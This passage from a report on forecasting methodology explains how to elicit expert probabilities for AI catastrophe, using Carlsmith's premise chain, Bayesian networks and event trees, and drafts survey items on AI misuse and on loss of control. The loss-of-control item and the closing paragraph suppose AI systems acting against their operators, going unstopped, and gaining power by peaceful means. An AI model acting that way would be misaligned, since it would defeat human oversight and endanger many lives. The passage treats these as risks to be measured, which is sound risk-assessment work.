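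0.5 × 0.8⁵ + 0.5 × 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.164,

or about 16%. If the first step happens, the expert should suspect that AI is hard to control and give the second step 68%. The later steps should get 76%, 79% and 80%. Few people would make such adjustments without help, and Carlsmith warns that it may be difficult to imagine properly what follows if the earlier premises are true.

A chain also leaves out every route to catastrophe that does not pass through all its steps. Carlsmith's third premise would be false if safe systems turned out to be fairly easy to build, but a careless company might still build a dangerous one. An AI system that runs a country's electricity supply could cause many deaths without seeking power. Carlsmith's 5% is therefore an estimate for one kind of loss of control. Engineers have the same problem with machines, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it is worse for AI. Standard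 methods assume that analysts can identify most failures in advance. They can do so for a reactor with well-understood parts, but AI systems work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error.

Organisers can reduce these distortions in several ways.

**Analysts should use few steps and ask experts about them in order.** Before each answer, the expert should describe the world in which all the earlier steps have happened. For a more formal version, analysts can draw a Bayesian network, a diagram of which steps depend on which. Jackson and colleagues note that the network lets analysts update the estimates as test results and incidents come in, but that well-calibrated numbers for it are hard to get from experts.

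Experts should also estimate the total probability directly, with a random half of the panel doing so before estimating the steps and the other half afterwards. If an expert gives 5% directly but their steps multiply to 0.2%, the organiser can ask them to reconsider a step, name a missing route or lower the direct estimate, and should not simply average the two figures. The expert's explanation may be more useful than either number.

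Engineers use event trees to follow an initial fault forwards to its possible results, and fault trees to trace a disaster back to its possible causes. A survey can also work backwards, by asking experts to imagine that AI has killed more than a million people by 2036 and to estimate the chance that it happened through the listed steps. If multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives 2%, but experts think those steps account for only 70% of the imagined disasters, the estimate of the total risk should be about 2.9% (2% divided by 0.7).

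An organiser could test whether breaking a threat into steps improves forecasts by trying it on ordinary events. Some forecasters would estimate the chance of a given kind of cyberattack next year, and others would estimate the chance of each step leading to it. After a few hundred such questions, their scores would show which approach is more accurate, at least for common events.

### A survey item for AI misuse

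The draft below sets its threshold in deaths alone, so that financial losses cannot count as the same kind of catastrophe. An organiser could repeat the draft with thresholds of 10,000 and 800 million deaths.

| Part | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Event | Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2036, people deliberately use AI in an attack, or a coordinated series of attacks, that kills more than 1 million people within two years. Without AI, the attack would probably have failed or killed far fewer people. |
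| Scenarios | Answer first for a world that keeps its present safeguards but adds none, then for one with strict checks on AI users and on buyers of dangerous materials, and finally for the future you actually expect. |
| Steps | For each scenario, give the chance that (1) suitable AI is available to potential attackers, (2) at least one group seriously tries to use it, (3) at least one attempt gets past the safeguards, (4) at least one such attack works, and (5) at least one kills more than 1 million people. Assume each time that the earlier steps have happened. |
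| Other routes | If such a catastrophe does happen, what is the chance that it happens in a way these steps leave out? |
| Answer scale | Give the lowest and highest plausible values, then your best estimate of the event's overall probability. Use a percentage or "1 in N". The form will show you both. |
| Comparison | What is the chance that a pandemic of natural origin kills more than 1 million people within two years, starting in the same period? |
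| Borderline cases | Include an attacker who releases an AI system in order to cause mass deaths, even if the attacker can no longer stop it. |

The scenarios with and without new safeguards matter because the 2025 biological-risk panel expected safeguards to make a large difference. A government needs the third scenario's estimate to compare AI with other dangers, because people who estimate flood risk don't assume that a country will stop improving its flood defences.

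Asking experts about a natural pandemic as well helps to detect misunderstandings. Influenza pandemics in 1918, 1957 and 1968 and covid-19 each killed about a million people or more, which suggests roughly a 30% chance of another in ten years. An expert who answers 0.1% either has an unusual view of pandemics or has misread the scale, and the organiser should find out which before using the expert's answer about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute compared AI catastrophe with catastrophe from any cause, to which the median expert gave a 15% chance by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. But that figure includes AI catastrophes, so it is not an independent check.

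### A survey item for loss of control

For loss of control, the scenarios concern how capable AI becomes. The organiser should use the same period, death toll and comparison as for misuse, so that readers can place the two answers side by side.

| Part | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Event | Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2036, AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, who cannot readily stop them, and this kills more than 1 million people within two years. |
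| Scenarios | Answer first for a world in which AI is still only a capable assistant at the end of 2030, then for one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. In both, assume no new safeguards. Finally, answer for the future you actually expect. |
| Steps | For each scenario, give the chance that (1) AI systems are able to cause harm on this scale without human help, (2) somebody runs such a system with access to the outside world, (3) it acts against its operators' intentions in a way that could kill many people, (4) neither its operators nor governments stop it in time, and (5) more than 1 million people die. Assume each time that the earlier steps have happened. |
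| Other routes | If such a catastrophe does happen, what is the chance that it happens in a way these steps leave out? |
| Answer scale | Give the lowest and highest plausible values, then your best estimate of the event's overall probability. Use a percentage or "1 in N". The form will show you both. |
| Comparison | What is the chance that a pandemic of natural origin kills more than 1 million people within two years, starting in the same period? |
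| Borderline cases | Exclude cases in which somebody released or directed the system in order to cause mass deaths. Include systems that criminals stole for another purpose, such as fraud, and then could not stop. |

The rules for borderline cases classify each catastrophe by whether a person intended mass deaths. Without these rules, an expert could count a stolen system that runs out of control under both misuse and loss of control, or under neither.

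Many specialists also worry about an outcome that the death toll leaves out, which is humanity permanently losing control of its future. Carlsmith points out that AI systems could gain power largely by peaceful means, such as providing valuable goods and services, so this could happen before anyone had died. The organiser should ask about it in a separate question, because if it shared a threshold with mass deaths, the answers would again combine two different events in one percentage.
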